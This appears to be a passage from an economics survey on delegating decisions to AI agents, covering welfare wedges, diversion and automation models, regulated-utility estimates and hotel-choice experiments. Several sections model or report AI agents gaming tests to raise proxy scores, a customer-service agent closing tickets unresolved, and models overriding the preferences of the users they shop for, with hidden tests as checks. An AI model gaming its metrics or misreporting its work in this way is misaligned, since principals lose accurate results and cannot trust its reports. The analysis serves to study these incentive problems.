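Like the farm manager, the employee makes less effort when they might be overruled or have a fallback. Here, effort falls by half if the AI has authority and by almost as much if the employee does. The principal does best without an AI, and would adopt one only if it succeeded more than about 61% of the time.

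Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may deliberately use a less reliable AI than it could. It may even prefer one that makes suggestions the employee dislikes, because the employee will then work harder to avoid them. They use the employee's payoff only to predict effort, and they choose the arrangement that is best for the principal.

A planner who maximizes the sum of the principal's and employee's payoffs would adopt the AI and leave authority with the employee. The wedge between this optimum and the principal's is 0.093, and it arises because the principal ignores what the employee saves in effort and gains from having a fallback. Both would be better off if the employee took a pay cut of 0.1 in return for the AI, but the model does not include wages.

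### When a vaguer prediction is better

A principal may also want to weaken an algorithm because of how a person will respond to its predictions. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) models an algorithm that publishes a prediction and a principal who either acts on it or lets a human agent decide. The agent has extra information but different preferences from the principal. Xu's example is the child protection service of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm scores reports of maltreatment. The highest-scoring reports go forward automatically, and a social worker decides the rest.

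Suppose the service wants to investigate whenever the chance that a child is in danger is at least 30%. The social worker finds investigations burdensome and wants to investigate only when the chance is at least 50%. The worker sees a sign, either worrying or reassuring, that is right 80% of the time.

At a score of 40%, a worrying sign raises the chance to 73% and a reassuring one lowers it to 14%. The worker investigates after a worrying sign but not after a reassuring one, as the service would with the same information, so the service should delegate. At a score of 70%, a reassuring sign lowers the chance only to 37%. The worker would then drop a case that the service would investigate, so the service should investigate without asking the worker. Xu proves that delegation is strictly better only if the agent's information could lead to either decision and the principal would agree with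 both. In this example, that condition holds for scores between 20% and 63%.

Below 20%, the worker does not investigate even after seeing a worrying sign. A precise algorithm can therefore do harm. Suppose 250 of every 1,000 reports involve a child in danger, and the service counts a missed child as a loss of 7 and a needless investigation as a loss of 3.

| Algorithm | Reports with low score | Reports with high score | Service's loss |
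|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 800 |
| Most informative available | 846 at 15% | 154 at 80% | 981 |
| Less informative | 917 at 20% | 83 at 80% | 747 |

With no algorithm, the worker investigates whenever there is a worrying sign. With the most informative algorithm, the low score is 15%, and a worrying sign raises the chance only to 41%, so the worker ignores it. The better design flags fewer cases and leaves the low score just high enough for the worker to act on a worrying sign. As in *Friend or Foe*, the best limit on information is one-sided, though here it is meant to influence a human rather than restrain an AI.

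These results also count against rules that require a human to make every decision. At a score of 70%, such a rule would raise the service's expected loss per report from 0.9 to 1.16. Xu warns of welfare losses to society from such rules, but the model measures only the principal's payoff. A planner would also count the worker's burden and the strain of a needless investigation on a family, which are reasons to investigate less often. If counting these raised the planner's threshold for investigating above 41%, the planner would agree with the worker about the low-scoring cases and would choose the most informative algorithm. Any harm to children that the service undercounts would be a reason to investigate more often.

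### When the worker delegates

Employees often decide for themselves whether to hand a task to an AI. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task personally, delegate it to an AI and check the result, or delegate it without checking. The worker is the principal in this case, and the worker's employer bears much of the harm from errors.

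In the main numerical example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 14 more than failure to the worker and 26 more to the institution. For a worker of middling efficiency, doing the task takes effort worth 2.5, and the institution bears a further cost of 30% of that, such as compensation for the workload. If this worker cannot spot the AI's mistakes, checking is pointless. By delegating, the worker then loses 1.4 from the lower success rate but saves 2.5 in effort, a net gain of 1.1. The institution loses 2.6 and saves 0.75, a net loss of 1.85.

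Huang and colleagues keep the two payoffs separate and do not compute total welfare. If total welfare is the sum of the two payoffs, delegation lowers it by 0.75 per task. A planner would have the worker do the task, so the wedge between the principal's optimum and the social optimum is 0.75 per task.

By contrast, a worker who is good enough at checking to find it worthwhile to catch 40% of the AI's errors gains 1.55 from delegating, and the institution gains 0.59. AI therefore widens the gap between workers who can judge its output and those who cannot, even if all of them behave rationally.

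A better AI can also make the institution worse off. A faster worker, for whom the task takes effort worth only 1, will not delegate to an AI that succeeds 65% of the time. If the AI improves to 70%, a worker who delegates loses 0.7 from lower success but saves 1 in effort. The worker therefore switches from doing every task to delegating them all, and unless the worker can check the results, the institution loses 1 per task.

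Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with data on doctors who read chest X-rays. One doctor got every diagnosis right in 45% of 38 cases without the AI's output. With it, the share fell to 39%, but the doctor took about a third less time. That fits the model's trade-off between effort and quality, though the difference in accuracy is only two cases.

The institution could pay a bonus for success. The bonus would have to be about 11 to stop the worker of medium efficiency from delegating to the AI. This would cost the institution 8.25 per task on average and prevent a loss of 1.85, so it would rather accept the errors. A planner who gave both parties equal weight would treat the bonus as a transfer between them and would require it, unless the institution could forbid the worker to use the AI.

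## Market-wide models: when many firms delegate at once

The models so far have one principal and one agent, with wages and prices fixed. When thousands of firms delegate at once, their choices change wages and prices, which in turn affect how other firms' agents behave.

If one company's purchases of computing time push up the price, other buyers lose what the sellers gain, so the effect on prices does not usually create a welfare wedge. But *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* (Greenwald and Stiglitz, 1986) showed that such effects rarely cancel out when information is imperfect.

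The software vendor from the theory of hidden effort shows why. Its client paid a bonus of 0.4 for a success worth 0.8, so the vendor stopped at the point where one more unit of effort would have cost 0.4 and been worth 0.8. Suppose 1,000 such vendors buy computing time in the same market, and another company's contracts raise the price by 1%. Each vendor then cuts its effort by 1%, or 0.004, and total surplus falls by 0.004 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.0016 per vendor. The higher price transfers money to the sellers of computing time, but nobody benefits from the lost effort, and the company that caused it has no reason to take it into account.

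Greenwald and Stiglitz conclude that there are almost always taxes that would make some people better off and nobody worse off, even if the government knows no more than the market does. This result is stronger than the one for a single buyer and supplier, where the wedge was a loss only if their payoffs were added together, because in a market with many principals there is usually a loss even without adding payoffs. Stiglitz (1991), in *The Invisible Hand and Modern Welfare Economics*, reviews what this implies for the first welfare theorem, which states that competitive markets are efficient if everything that matters has a price. The size and direction of the wedge depend on the market.

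### An economy of AI agents

Pinter works out the principal's optimum and the social optimum for an economy of identical firms, each too small to affect wages. Each owner installs computing capacity A and hands it to an AI agent. The agent puts an amount a into useful work and diverts the rest, b, to raising its proxy score, for instance by gaming tests. The owner then hires workers, and output depends on labour and useful capacity. Owners know their agents' objectives but cannot enforce how the agents use the capacity, so the problem is hidden effort rather than private information about aims or costs.

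The agent chooses b to maximise

s·Π(A − b) + ψ ln(1 + b/b₀),

where Π is the firm's profit and s is the share of it that people can expect to keep. The second term is the proxy score. Its weight is ψ, and b₀ determines how quickly further diversion stops adding to it. If the agent diverts anything, it stops where

s·Π′(a) = ψ/(b₀ + b).

The left side is the expected profit from one more unit of useful work, and the right side is the proxy score from one more unit of diversion. If ψ is small enough, even the first unit of diversion reduces expected profit by more than it raises the proxy score, so the agent diverts nothing, although its aims differ from the owner's.

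Wage changes limit diversion. If all the agents divert more, firms want fewer workers, and the wage falls because the number of workers is fixed. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful capacity more profitable at the margin. This raises the left side of the condition, so some capacity returns to useful work.

Diversion also creates a risk for everyone. Pinter mentions the July 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face as an example of AI agents affecting systems outside their own firm. In the model, a common loss occurs with probability

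q = 1 − e^(−ξX),

where X is total diversion and ξ measures how dangerous it is. The loss leaves people with a fraction ρ of their income, so s = 1 − q + ρq. It does not reduce the proxy score, since an agent that has passed a test keeps the credit. A higher risk therefore makes useful work less attractive to the agents, and they divert more, which raises the risk again.

The strength of this feedback is Γ, the amount of further diversion that one unit of diversion causes through the added risk. If Γ is below 1, each round of diversion is smaller than the last and the feedback dies out. If Γ is above 1 over some range, the economy can have several equilibria. In one of Pinter's examples, where a common loss destroys 99% of output, the agents may divert 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity, depending on how much diversion they expect from one another.

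### Why the market installs too much capacity

To find the wedge, Pinter adds an earlier stage in which households decide how much capacity to install. They start with wealth E, spend κA²/2 on capacity and consume the rest, c. Later they consume the economy's output Y, or ρY if there is a common loss. Welfare is

W = ln c + β(ln Y + q ln ρ),

where β is the weight on later consumption. The agents' proxy scores do not count. The planner can choose A but has no more control over the agents than the owners do, so the best A for the planner gives the constrained social optimum.

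Suppose every firm adds one unit of capacity. Let g₃ be the resulting proportional rise in output, x the rise in total diversion, and q′ the rise in the probability of a loss per unit of diversion. Welfare then changes by

W′ = −κA/c + βg₃ + βq′x ln ρ.

An individual owner treats the wage and the risk as fixed. Let g₁ be the extra income the owner expects from one more unit, as a proportion of output. The owner invests until κA/c = βg₁. Finally, let g₂ be the proportional rise in output if wages adjusted but the risk did not. Substituting the owner's condition into W′ and adding and subtracting βg₂ gives, at the market's choice,

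W′ = β(g₂ − g₁) + β(g₃ − g₂) + βq′x ln ρ.

Pinter calls these terms the price wedge, the incentive wedge and the direct-risk wedge. Their sum is the marginal wedge. All three are negative in a one-sector economy if the agents divert some capacity and Γ is below 1.

In Pinter's main example, workers receive 40% of output, a common loss halves people's income, and the market installs 1 unit of capacity. The agents divert 34% of that capacity, and Γ is only 0.028. An owner who takes the wage as given expects the agent to put 69% of an additional unit into useful work. But when every firm adds a unit, they compete for the same workers and the wage rises. Useful work becomes less profitable, so the agents put only 65% of the new capacity into it. This is the price wedge. The higher wage itself only moves income from owners to workers, and the loss comes from the diversion that the higher wage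 causes.

The incentive wedge arises because more diversion raises risk, and higher risk weakens the agents' interest in profit. The useful share of the new capacity falls again, to 64%. The direct-risk wedge is the greater chance that people lose half of what the economy produces. Owners account for the risk of a loss when they value future profits, but each owner is too small to change that risk.

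| At the market's choice | Welfare per unit of capacity |
|---|---|
| Private marginal benefit (equal to marginal cost) | 0.200 |
| Price wedge | −0.012 |
| Incentive wedge | −0.003 |
| Direct-risk wedge | −0.044 |
| Social marginal benefit | 0.141 |

The planner would install about 0.86 units. Compared with the market's choice, this lowers output by about 3%, but it saves a quarter of the installation cost and reduces the probability of a common loss from 6.6% to 5.7%.

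The marginal wedge is almost 30% of the private benefit, but the welfare wedge between the two levels of capacity is only about 0.2% of consumption. If owners could enforce how the agents used capacity, there would be no diversion and no common risk, and welfare would be higher than in the market outcome by about 6.5% of consumption. Nearly all of that gap is information loss. In this example, better control over the agents would therefore be worth far more than correcting the amount of investment.

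Some of these results depend on details of the model. A small increase in capacity raises welfare if Γ is above 1, as it is in the middle equilibrium of the three. If owners must hire workers before the agents allocate capacity, the price wedge disappears because each owner allows for the effect of hiring on the agent, but the two wedges that come from risk remain.

Firms' spending on control can also be inefficient. In Pinter, owners can buy checks, such as hidden tests, that reduce the weight an agent puts on the proxy score. When all firms check more, useful work expands and wages rise, which undoes part of the benefit. Without common risk, firms would buy slightly too many checks. But welfare would rise if firms moved a little spending from capacity to checks, because diversion would fall without a loss of useful work.

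### When one sector invests too little

With two sectors, more capacity in one can reduce diversion in the other. Suppose a final product combines software with consumer devices, and its makers always spend half their revenue on each. If device firms install more capacity, they make more devices. Software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises, which gives agents in software firms a reason to move some of their existing capacity back into useful work.

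In Pinter's example, the software agents divert 61% of their capacity and the device agents 0.25%. One more unit of capacity in software raises total diversion by 0.634 units and lowers welfare by 0.066. One more unit in devices lowers total diversion by 0.021 and raises welfare by 0.011. The market thus invests too much in software and too little in devices. Device owners pay for their capacity but do not receive the value of the additional useful work in software firms. This price effect accounts for about 94% of the welfare gain, and lower risk accounts for the rest.

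A charge on capacity may therefore help or harm, depending on who pays it. The table shows the effects per unit of a small charge, assuming the government returns the revenue to households.

| Sector charged | Software capacity | Device capacity | Total diversion | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | −0.440 | +0.019 | −0.279 | +0.029 |
| Devices | +0.021 | −0.484 | +0.024 | −0.007 |
| Both | −0.419 | −0.465 | −0.256 | +0.022 |

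A charge on devices pushes some investment into software, where the agents divert most of what they get. If the government cannot tell the sectors apart, it can still raise welfare by charging both. A charge equal to 10% of the average marginal cost of capacity raises welfare by the equivalent of 0.047% of consumption when both sectors pay it, and by 0.078% when only software firms do.

Pinter tested 27 combinations of weights on the proxy scores, and a small expansion in devices raised welfare in 25 of them. In 11 of those 25 it also raised total diversion, but the additional production was worth more than the additional risk. The result is more sensitive to two other assumptions. If device agents could divert much more before the proxy score stopped rewarding them, expansion in devices would lower welfare. And if buyers could easily replace software with devices, a shortage of software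 would not raise its price enough to draw the agents back to useful work.

### What the parameter values rest on

Pinter chose the values in these examples to illustrate the model and did not estimate any of them from data. In the one-sector example, for instance, Pinter set the installation cost so that the market installs exactly 1 unit.

As a first step towards realistic values, Pinter asked four language models (versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok), three times each, to assess an imaginary population of 10,000 software firms over one year. Their central answers imply that agents divert between 1.0% and 6.6% of capacity, and that the yearly probability of a common loss is between 0.1% and 1.3%. Risk feedback adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion. The models also supplied 36 scenarios, two of which imply common-loss probabilities of about 68% and 83%.

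These answers are opinions, and most of the apparent good news comes from them. Pinter's calculation took from them the amount of capacity agents would divert without a common risk, and added only the effect of that risk. The survey also did not cover the cost of capacity, so it gives no estimate of the welfare wedge.

Low average diversion would not guarantee a small marginal wedge either, because the wedge depends on what agents do with additional capacity. If agents divert 2% of their current capacity, the model's formula implies that they would divert between 4% and 48% of an additional unit, depending on where b₀ lies in the range that Pinter considers. The language models did not assess b₀. Data on how agents' behaviour changes when they get more computing time would therefore be more useful than data on how much they divert now.

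### When a breach harms outsiders

A single firm can create a wedge like the direct-risk wedge without any change in wages or prices. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a firm that decides how widely to deploy AI agents and how much to spend on security. A more capable agent is more productive, but the firm also gives it wider access to data and systems, so an attacker who takes control of it can do more damage. Part of that damage falls on customers, business partners and others, and the firm ignores their share.

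Let λ measure how severe a breach is for the firm, and let e be the harm to outsiders for each unit of harm to the firm. With Choi's values for the other parameters, the firm's best level of deployment is

5 − 2√(2λ).

A regulator who can limit deployment, but must leave security spending to the firm, would choose

5 − (2 + e)√(2λ),

or zero if this is negative.

| Industry | λ | e | Firm's choice | Regulator's choice |
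|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.71 | 0.3 | 2.62 | 2.26 |
| Industrial | 1.14 | 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.22 |
| Financial services | 1.25 | 1.0 | 1.84 | 0.26 |
| Healthcare | 2.00 | 1.5 | 1.00 | 0 |

In financial services, the firm makes a profit of 1.69 from its agents while outsiders lose 2.91. Society loses 1.22 overall and would be better off if the firm did not use agents at all. If a regulator chose the level of deployment, society would gain 0.03. The welfare wedge, which is the difference between these two outcomes, is about 1.25, or three quarters of the firm's profit. A regulator who could also set security spending would require more of it and allow twice as much deployment, 0.53.

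The ranking of industries by λ follows IBM's figures for the average cost of a data breach. The values of e are assumptions, and Choi presents the numbers as illustrations, not as estimates of how much AI each industry should use. But they show how quickly the wedge grows with harm to outsiders. For a given λ, doubling e quadruples the wedge, as long as the regulator would still allow some deployment.

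### Too much automation with nothing hidden

Many firms together can delegate too much even when their agents are obedient and easy to observe. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026), N competing firms replace workers with AI that does exactly what its owners want, and every firm can foresee all the consequences. Workers are also customers, so automating a job reduces spending. The firm that automates the job keeps the whole saving in labour cost, but the fall in spending hurts all N firms equally.

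Suppose AI saves a firm 70% of the wage for each job it automates, and each lost job reduces spending on the industry's product by 35% of the wage. With seven firms, each one bears only a seventh of that reduction, or 5% of the wage. Automation also becomes harder as a firm does more of it, and the firm stops when this additional difficulty has used up the gain. In the example, each firm automates 65% of jobs, whereas 35% would give the highest total profit. In general, the gap between the two rates is

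D(1 − 1/N)/h,

where D is the spending lost per automated job and h is how quickly automation gets harder. It is zero for a monopolist, who bears the whole fall in spending, and it grows with the number of competitors.

Both owners and workers lose from this excess automation. Automating 35% of jobs would raise profits by 6.1% of the original wage bill, but automating 65% raises them by only 1.6%. Workers' income falls to 55% of its original level instead of 76%. Firms cannot solve the problem with a voluntary agreement, since each would gain by breaking it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a tax on profits or a universal basic income would not change how much firms automate, because neither affects the return on automating one more job. A tax on each automated job would reduce automation, and in the example it would have to be 30% of the wage, the part of the lost spending that falls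 on the firm's rivals.

These figures overstate the case for a wedge. The model holds output fixed, so lower spending lowers the price, and its welfare measure counts profits and workers' incomes but not buyers' gains from paying less. At least part of the firms' loss is therefore a transfer to buyers. The result also assumes that displaced workers do not recover all their lost income. If they moved into better-paid jobs, spending would rise with automation, and competing firms would automate too little.

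### Conditions for an efficient market

*Post-AGI Economies* examines when a market full of AI delegates would be efficient by extending the first welfare theorem to it. The usual proof still works. If another arrangement made one person better off and nobody worse off, people could not have afforded it at market prices, since otherwise they would have chosen it. It would therefore cost more in total than anything the economy can produce.

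For this argument to hold, everyone must take prices as given. Which AI systems, if any, have welfare that counts must be settled in advance. Every right that matters to people must have a price or stay fixed. Buyers must be able to verify what they are getting and who is liable for it. No one may manipulate another person's beliefs or preferences unless a price or a rule covers the effect. Each AI delegate must share its principal's aims or face a charge that leads it to choose as the principal would.

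Pinter's agents fail the last condition because they pursue the proxy score and give up nothing to do so. A failed condition removes the guarantee of efficiency but does not prove that the market is inefficient. Greenwald and Stiglitz provide much of the missing argument for inefficiency, finding that markets with imperfect information can almost always be improved.

*Post-AGI Economies* also shows that a principal's loss from using an imperfect delegate is at most twice the largest gap between their valuations of any single option. For example, a shopping agent that never misjudges a purchase by more than €5 can cost its user at most €10, which happens if it overrates a poor option by €5 and underrates the best one by €5. The limit applies to one principal choosing within a fixed budget at given prices. It does not cover harm to other people, or the effects on wages and risk in Pinter's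 model.

### Faithful agents that get in each other's way

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies what happens when each principal has its own agent and the agents affect one another. In its main example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beach road. The motorway is worth 6 to a car and the beach road 2, but if both cars take the same road, congestion reduces its value to each car by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road.

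Suppose the passengers value the routes exactly as their cars do. If the other car takes the motorway, a car gets 3 on the motorway and 2 on the beach road. If the other car takes the beach road, a car gets 6 on the motorway and 0 on the beach road. The motorway is better in both cases, so both cars take it and each passenger gets 3. If one car took the beach road instead, the total would be 8 rather than 6, and passengers who took turns would average 4 each. A planner could arrange this without any private information, so the whole loss of 2 is welfare wedge.

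Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss has no upper limit, even when every agent shares its principal's preferences and pursues them perfectly, and the game has only one equilibrium. For example, each of two agents might be able to gain 1 for its own principal by doing x of damage to the other principal. A faithful agent always does so, and each principal ends up worse off by x − 1, however large x is.

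Sourbut and colleagues distinguish problems of control, where an agent fails its own principal, from problems of cooperation, where agents fail to work well together. Either can come from conflicting preferences or a lack of ability. The two cars might do better if they could negotiate a binding agreement to take turns.

Coordination is less helpful when the agents' aims are wrong. Pinter considers a single provider whose system controls the agents of many firms and maximises their combined profits and proxy scores. Such a system would take into account both that diversion puts all its clients' income at risk and that useful work pushes up the wages those clients pay. In the one-sector example, with one system controlling every agent, the first effect raises the value of useful work to the system by about 19%, and the second lowers it by 40%. The system would therefore divert more capacity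 than separate agents do.

Conversely, an agent that disobeys its principal can raise the total payoff. If one of the two cars always took the beach road, against its passenger's wishes, the passengers' combined payoff would rise from 6 to 8. But its own passenger would get 2 instead of 3, so that passenger would have no reason to choose that car.

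## Estimates from regulated firms

The examples so far use invented agent costs to calculate the welfare wedge. To measure the loss in a real industry, an economist must find out how costs differ between agents, and agents keep this information private.

The usual solution is *structural estimation*. The economist assumes that observed prices, outputs or contracts are somebody's best choice in a known incentive problem, and infers the costs that would have led to that choice. The economist can then use those costs to calculate what would have happened under other rules.

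The result depends heavily on the incentive problem that the economist assumes. For example, regulated prices might be spread evenly between 2 and 6 for the monopoly whose consumers buy 10 − p units at a price of p. If the regulator gives profit full weight, the price equals the unit cost, so costs also run from 2 to 6 and there is no wedge at equal welfare weights. If the regulator gives profit no weight, Baron and Myerson's formula implies that costs run only from 2 to 4 and that the rest of the price limits the firm's rent. The wedge at equal welfare weights is then two thirds. Both assumptions fit the same prices, so distinguishing between them requires other data, such as the firms' actual costs.

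### Water in California

Wolak (1994), in *An Econometric Analysis of the Asymmetric Information, Regulator-Utility Interaction*, pioneered this approach with data on California's Class A water utilities. He modeled the best regulation first for a regulator that sees the utility's private information, and then for one that knows only how that information is distributed. The second model described the utilities' costs and output better. Wolak calculated that private information had raised production costs noticeably but not overwhelmingly. The main harm was to consumers, because the utilities produced less.

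Wolak compares the outcome under full information with the regulator's optimum without it, so the comparison covers the whole shortfall from the first best. All of that shortfall is information loss if the regulator weighs everyone's interests as society does, but some of it is welfare wedge if society cares about the utility's profit more than the regulator does.

*Measuring the Welfare Gains from Optimal Incentive Regulation* (Abito, 2019) points out that this method, which Brocas and others also used in 2006, cannot show what a better rule would achieve because it treats existing regulation as already optimal.

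### Buses in France

*Incentive regulatory policies* (Gagnepain and Ivaldi, 2002) studies 59 French urban transport networks from 1985 to 1993, without assuming that existing contracts were optimal. In each city, a local authority (the principal) owns the vehicles and hires one operator (the agent). Under a *cost-plus* contract, the authority reimburses whatever the operator spends, so the operator gains nothing by saving money. Under a *fixed-price* contract, the operator receives a set subsidy and keeps any savings.

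Gagnepain and Ivaldi assume that managers of networks on cost-plus contracts make no effort to cut costs, so spending on those networks shows how inefficient the operations are. Managers on fixed-price contracts correct as much of the same inefficiency as they find worthwhile, and spending on their networks reflects what remains. The difference in spending shows how burdensome managers find effort.

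This works only if inefficient operators were no more likely to have one type of contract than the other. Gagnepain and Ivaldi argue that local history determined the contracts, and only 1.1% of arrangements switched type in nine years. They also found no significant difference in underlying efficiency between the two groups of operators. In the raw data, average costs were 30% higher under fixed-price contracts, but for a network of average size facing average input prices, the estimated cost was 4% lower under those contracts.

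They then compared the actual contract in 14 cities with two alternatives. In one, the authority knows the operator's inefficiency, which gives the first best. In the other, it knows only the lowest and highest levels of inefficiency across all the networks, and offers the best contract it can.

| City | Current contract | Gain from best contract with little information | Gain from full information | Difference |
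|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bordeaux | Cost-plus | 24,766 | 32,919 | 8,153 |
| Dijon | Cost-plus | 6,917 | 10,046 | 3,129 |
| Cannes | Cost-plus | 609 | 1,922 | 1,313 |
| Toulouse | Fixed-price | −3,178 | 6,167 | 9,345 |
| Lille | Fixed-price | −11,454 | 2 | 11,456 |

(Amounts are in thousands of francs. The average network in the full sample cost 117.5 million francs a year to run.)

The first column of gains shows what a city would gain by replacing its contract with a better feasible one. The last column is an upper limit on the information loss, since a real authority knows more about inefficiency than its lowest and highest levels. Together, the seven cost-plus cities fell short of the first best by 78 million francs. At least 69% of this shortfall came from using a poor contract, and at most 31% from hidden information.

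In the seven fixed-price cities, the existing contract was better than anything a poorly informed authority could offer. Four of these cities had almost nothing to gain from full information, and Gagnepain and Ivaldi infer that their authorities knew the operators' costs almost perfectly.

None of these figures is a welfare wedge. To estimate what public money costs taxpayers, Gagnepain and Ivaldi assumed that each authority chose output and fares to maximise social welfare, which makes the principal's aims the same as society's. They also assumed that each network's inefficiency stayed constant for nine years, which they acknowledge is restrictive because it prevents firms from improving.

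### Electricity in the United States

Abito studied data from 1988 to 1999 on American electricity companies. All of them owned coal-fired plants covered by the first phase of the Acid Rain Program, a federal scheme that required permits to emit sulphur dioxide. A state commission set each company's prices in a proceeding called a rate case, which took just over a year on average. Prices then stayed roughly fixed until the next rate case. Cutting fuel costs during a rate case would only lower the price a company could charge, but between rate cases the company kept what it saved.

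The companies burned 4% to 6% more fuel per unit of electricity during a rate case than in the following year. Abito assumes that they made no effort to save fuel during rate cases and the efficient level of effort afterwards. Abito can then infer a company's underlying efficiency from its costs during the rate case, and how burdensome effort is from the fall in costs afterwards.

Abito used these estimates to simulate other contracts, assuming that a ton of sulphur dioxide does $100 of harm and that each dollar of public money costs society $1.30. The table shows the yearly gains compared with reimbursing all costs. The figures for the single fixed price and the first best follow from amounts Abito reports.

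| Contract | Gain per year |
|---|---|
| One fixed price for every company | $368 million |
| Choice between a fixed price and full reimbursement | about $446 million |
| Best feasible contract | $686 million |
| First best | at least $908 million |

A single fixed price must be high enough to keep the least efficient company in business, so every other company earns a rent. Compared with the best feasible contract, a fixed price reduces the cost of generating electricity and limiting emissions by $203 million and pollution damage by $19 million. But its higher rents cost society $540 million, so the best feasible contract is better by $318 million. A planner with full information could achieve both savings without paying the rents, so the information loss is at least $222 million.

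Offering a choice between a fixed price and reimbursement works well because a few companies are extremely inefficient. The least efficient quarter choose reimbursement and make no effort, so the fixed price does not have to cover their costs and the other companies earn less rent. This simple menu achieves about 65% of the gain from the best feasible contract, which would be much harder to design and run.

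The $686 million, equivalent to an 11% cut in electricity prices, is the gain from replacing full reimbursement with the best feasible contract. It would equal the welfare wedge between the principal's optimum and the social optimum only if full reimbursement best served the commissions' own objectives. Abito takes those objectives as given and does not estimate them. The law required prices that covered costs and gave investors a fair return, so the commissions may have used full reimbursement because of legal limits rather than preference.

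Abito argues that the estimate is a lower bound. If companies made less than the efficient effort between rate cases, the model overstates how burdensome effort is and so understates the gain from encouraging it. But Abito measures the gain against full reimbursement in every year. Abito also assumes that companies already make the efficient effort between rate cases, so the gain over the regulation in force should be smaller.

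The data are also thin, as only 26 companies completed two rate cases in the period. Companies may have started rate cases when their costs were already high. Abito corrects for this statistically, and also finds that companies usually gave other reasons, such as adding a new plant, in about 50 randomly chosen cases. Some of the differences in efficiency that the model treats as hidden may come from things regulators could see, in which case the model overstates their lack of information.

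### Officials with aims of their own

A study that measures the welfare wedge has to estimate what the principal wants instead of assuming it. *Measuring the Dynamic Efficiency Costs of Regulators' Preferences* (Timmins 2002) does this for managers of city water utilities in the western United States, who price water well below the cost of supplying one more unit and so deplete underground reserves inefficiently. The paper infers the managers' objectives from the data and estimates the resulting loss in total surplus. Because the loss comes from the managers' own aims, it is closer to a welfare wedge than the French or American figures. The managers' prices are too low, unlike those in Baron and Myerson's model, which are too high.

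Kang and Silveira, in *Understanding Disparities in Punishment*, studied the value of regulators' discretion. Californian regulators often impose different punishments for water pollution violations that look the same. They might be responding to differences in polluters' compliance costs or acting on their own preferences. Kang and Silveira used a period when enforcement became stricter to separate the two explanations. They found that compliance costs explained most of the variation, so the regulators' useful knowledge mattered more than their bias. Forcing regulators to ignore polluters' characteristics would raise enforcement costs and reduce compliance among some polluters.

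### Would the figures carry over to AI?

A power company's efficiency changes slowly. Abito estimates that about two thirds of a difference in efficiency carries over from one rate case to the next. An AI vendor can change its costs overnight by switching language models, as the agent can in Sreenivas and Larson's model, so past costs may be of little use in predicting future ones.

Many firms may also use the same AI model. Each of the 59 bus networks provides a separate observation of efficiency, but 59 firms using one AI model may together provide little more than one. Sharing a model makes it harder to estimate how agents differ, but it could also reduce the information loss, because firms can learn about their own agent from one another's experience.

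Abito can infer effort from costs because a power company presumably wants to keep the money it saves. An AI agent's objective is less certain. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Kirshner and others in which language models behaved more as economic theory predicts when they deliberated longer. In another, by Phelps and Ranson, a model's earlier alignment could override the preferences of the user it was shopping for. An economist who assumed the wrong objective would misjudge the cost of effort.

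The output of an AI agent can also be hard to measure, unlike a power plant's electricity, which is metered. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of a customer service agent that is told to resolve tickets quickly and closes them unresolved. A study that counted closed tickets as output would find this agent highly efficient.

Contracts that let an agent keep its savings can still work for an AI vendor. A vendor that charges per token is much like a bus operator on a cost-plus contract, and one that charges per completed task is like an operator on a fixed-price contract. The French results suggest that charging per task would encourage the vendor to save computing time, although it would also encourage it to use a cheaper model that gives worse answers.

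A firm that runs its own agent has no vendor to motivate and mainly has to decide what the agent may do without approval. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, giving an agent wider rights to act reduces the cost of monitoring it but increases the losses from bad decisions. Kang and Silveira's work on discretion is a better guide to this case than estimates of what incentive contracts can achieve.

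Researchers who study AI have an advantage because they can give copies of the same agent the same task under different terms, whereas Abito had to compare power companies in different years.

No comparable estimate appears to exist for any AI system in commercial use. Pinter's figures for diverted computing capacity are the opinions of language models. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (2026) defines a marginal wedge for decisions that people delegate to AI agents, but it compares AI systems in a laboratory. Its measure of welfare depends on what the agent did, what the user wanted and which alternatives were available, and a company's logs may record only what the agent did. An insurer could provide better evidence if it varied which claims go to an employee in a way unrelated to their difficulty. If it also recorded customers' losses from errors as well as its own, an economist could estimate the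 marginal wedge without assuming what the agent wants.

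## Experiments with AI agents acting for people

Researchers running an experiment set what each outcome is worth to each participant, so they can measure losses that would not appear in a company's logs. The simplest experiments compare an agent's choices with those its principal would have made, which measures what the principal loses from a poorly matched agent. Evidence on the welfare wedge has to come from experiments that also include another party, such as a customer or a trading partner, or a whole group.

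### Choosing on a user's behalf

In September 2025, OpenAI announced a service that lets people buy products inside ChatGPT (*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, 2025). An agent that shops for someone must make trade-offs that the user never spelled out. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues studied these trade-offs in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) by giving three language models 240 choices between two hotel rooms in Hong Kong. The rooms cost between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200 a night and differed in six features. The models had no information about the user they were choosing for.

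Reusens and colleagues assumed that each feature adds a fixed amount to a room's appeal and that each extra dollar subtracts a fixed amount. A feature's implied value is the price increase that would cancel its appeal. The table compares these values, in Hong Kong dollars, with those from an earlier study of human guests.

| Feature | Human guests | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
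| Harbour view | 771 | 511 | 116 | 264 |
| Access to the hotel club | 437 | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 |
| Wine and beer in the minibar | 226 | 325 | 304 | 165 |
| Smartphone for guests | 164 | 1,287 | 377 | 128 |
| Refundable booking | 122 | 1,616 | 712 | 439 |

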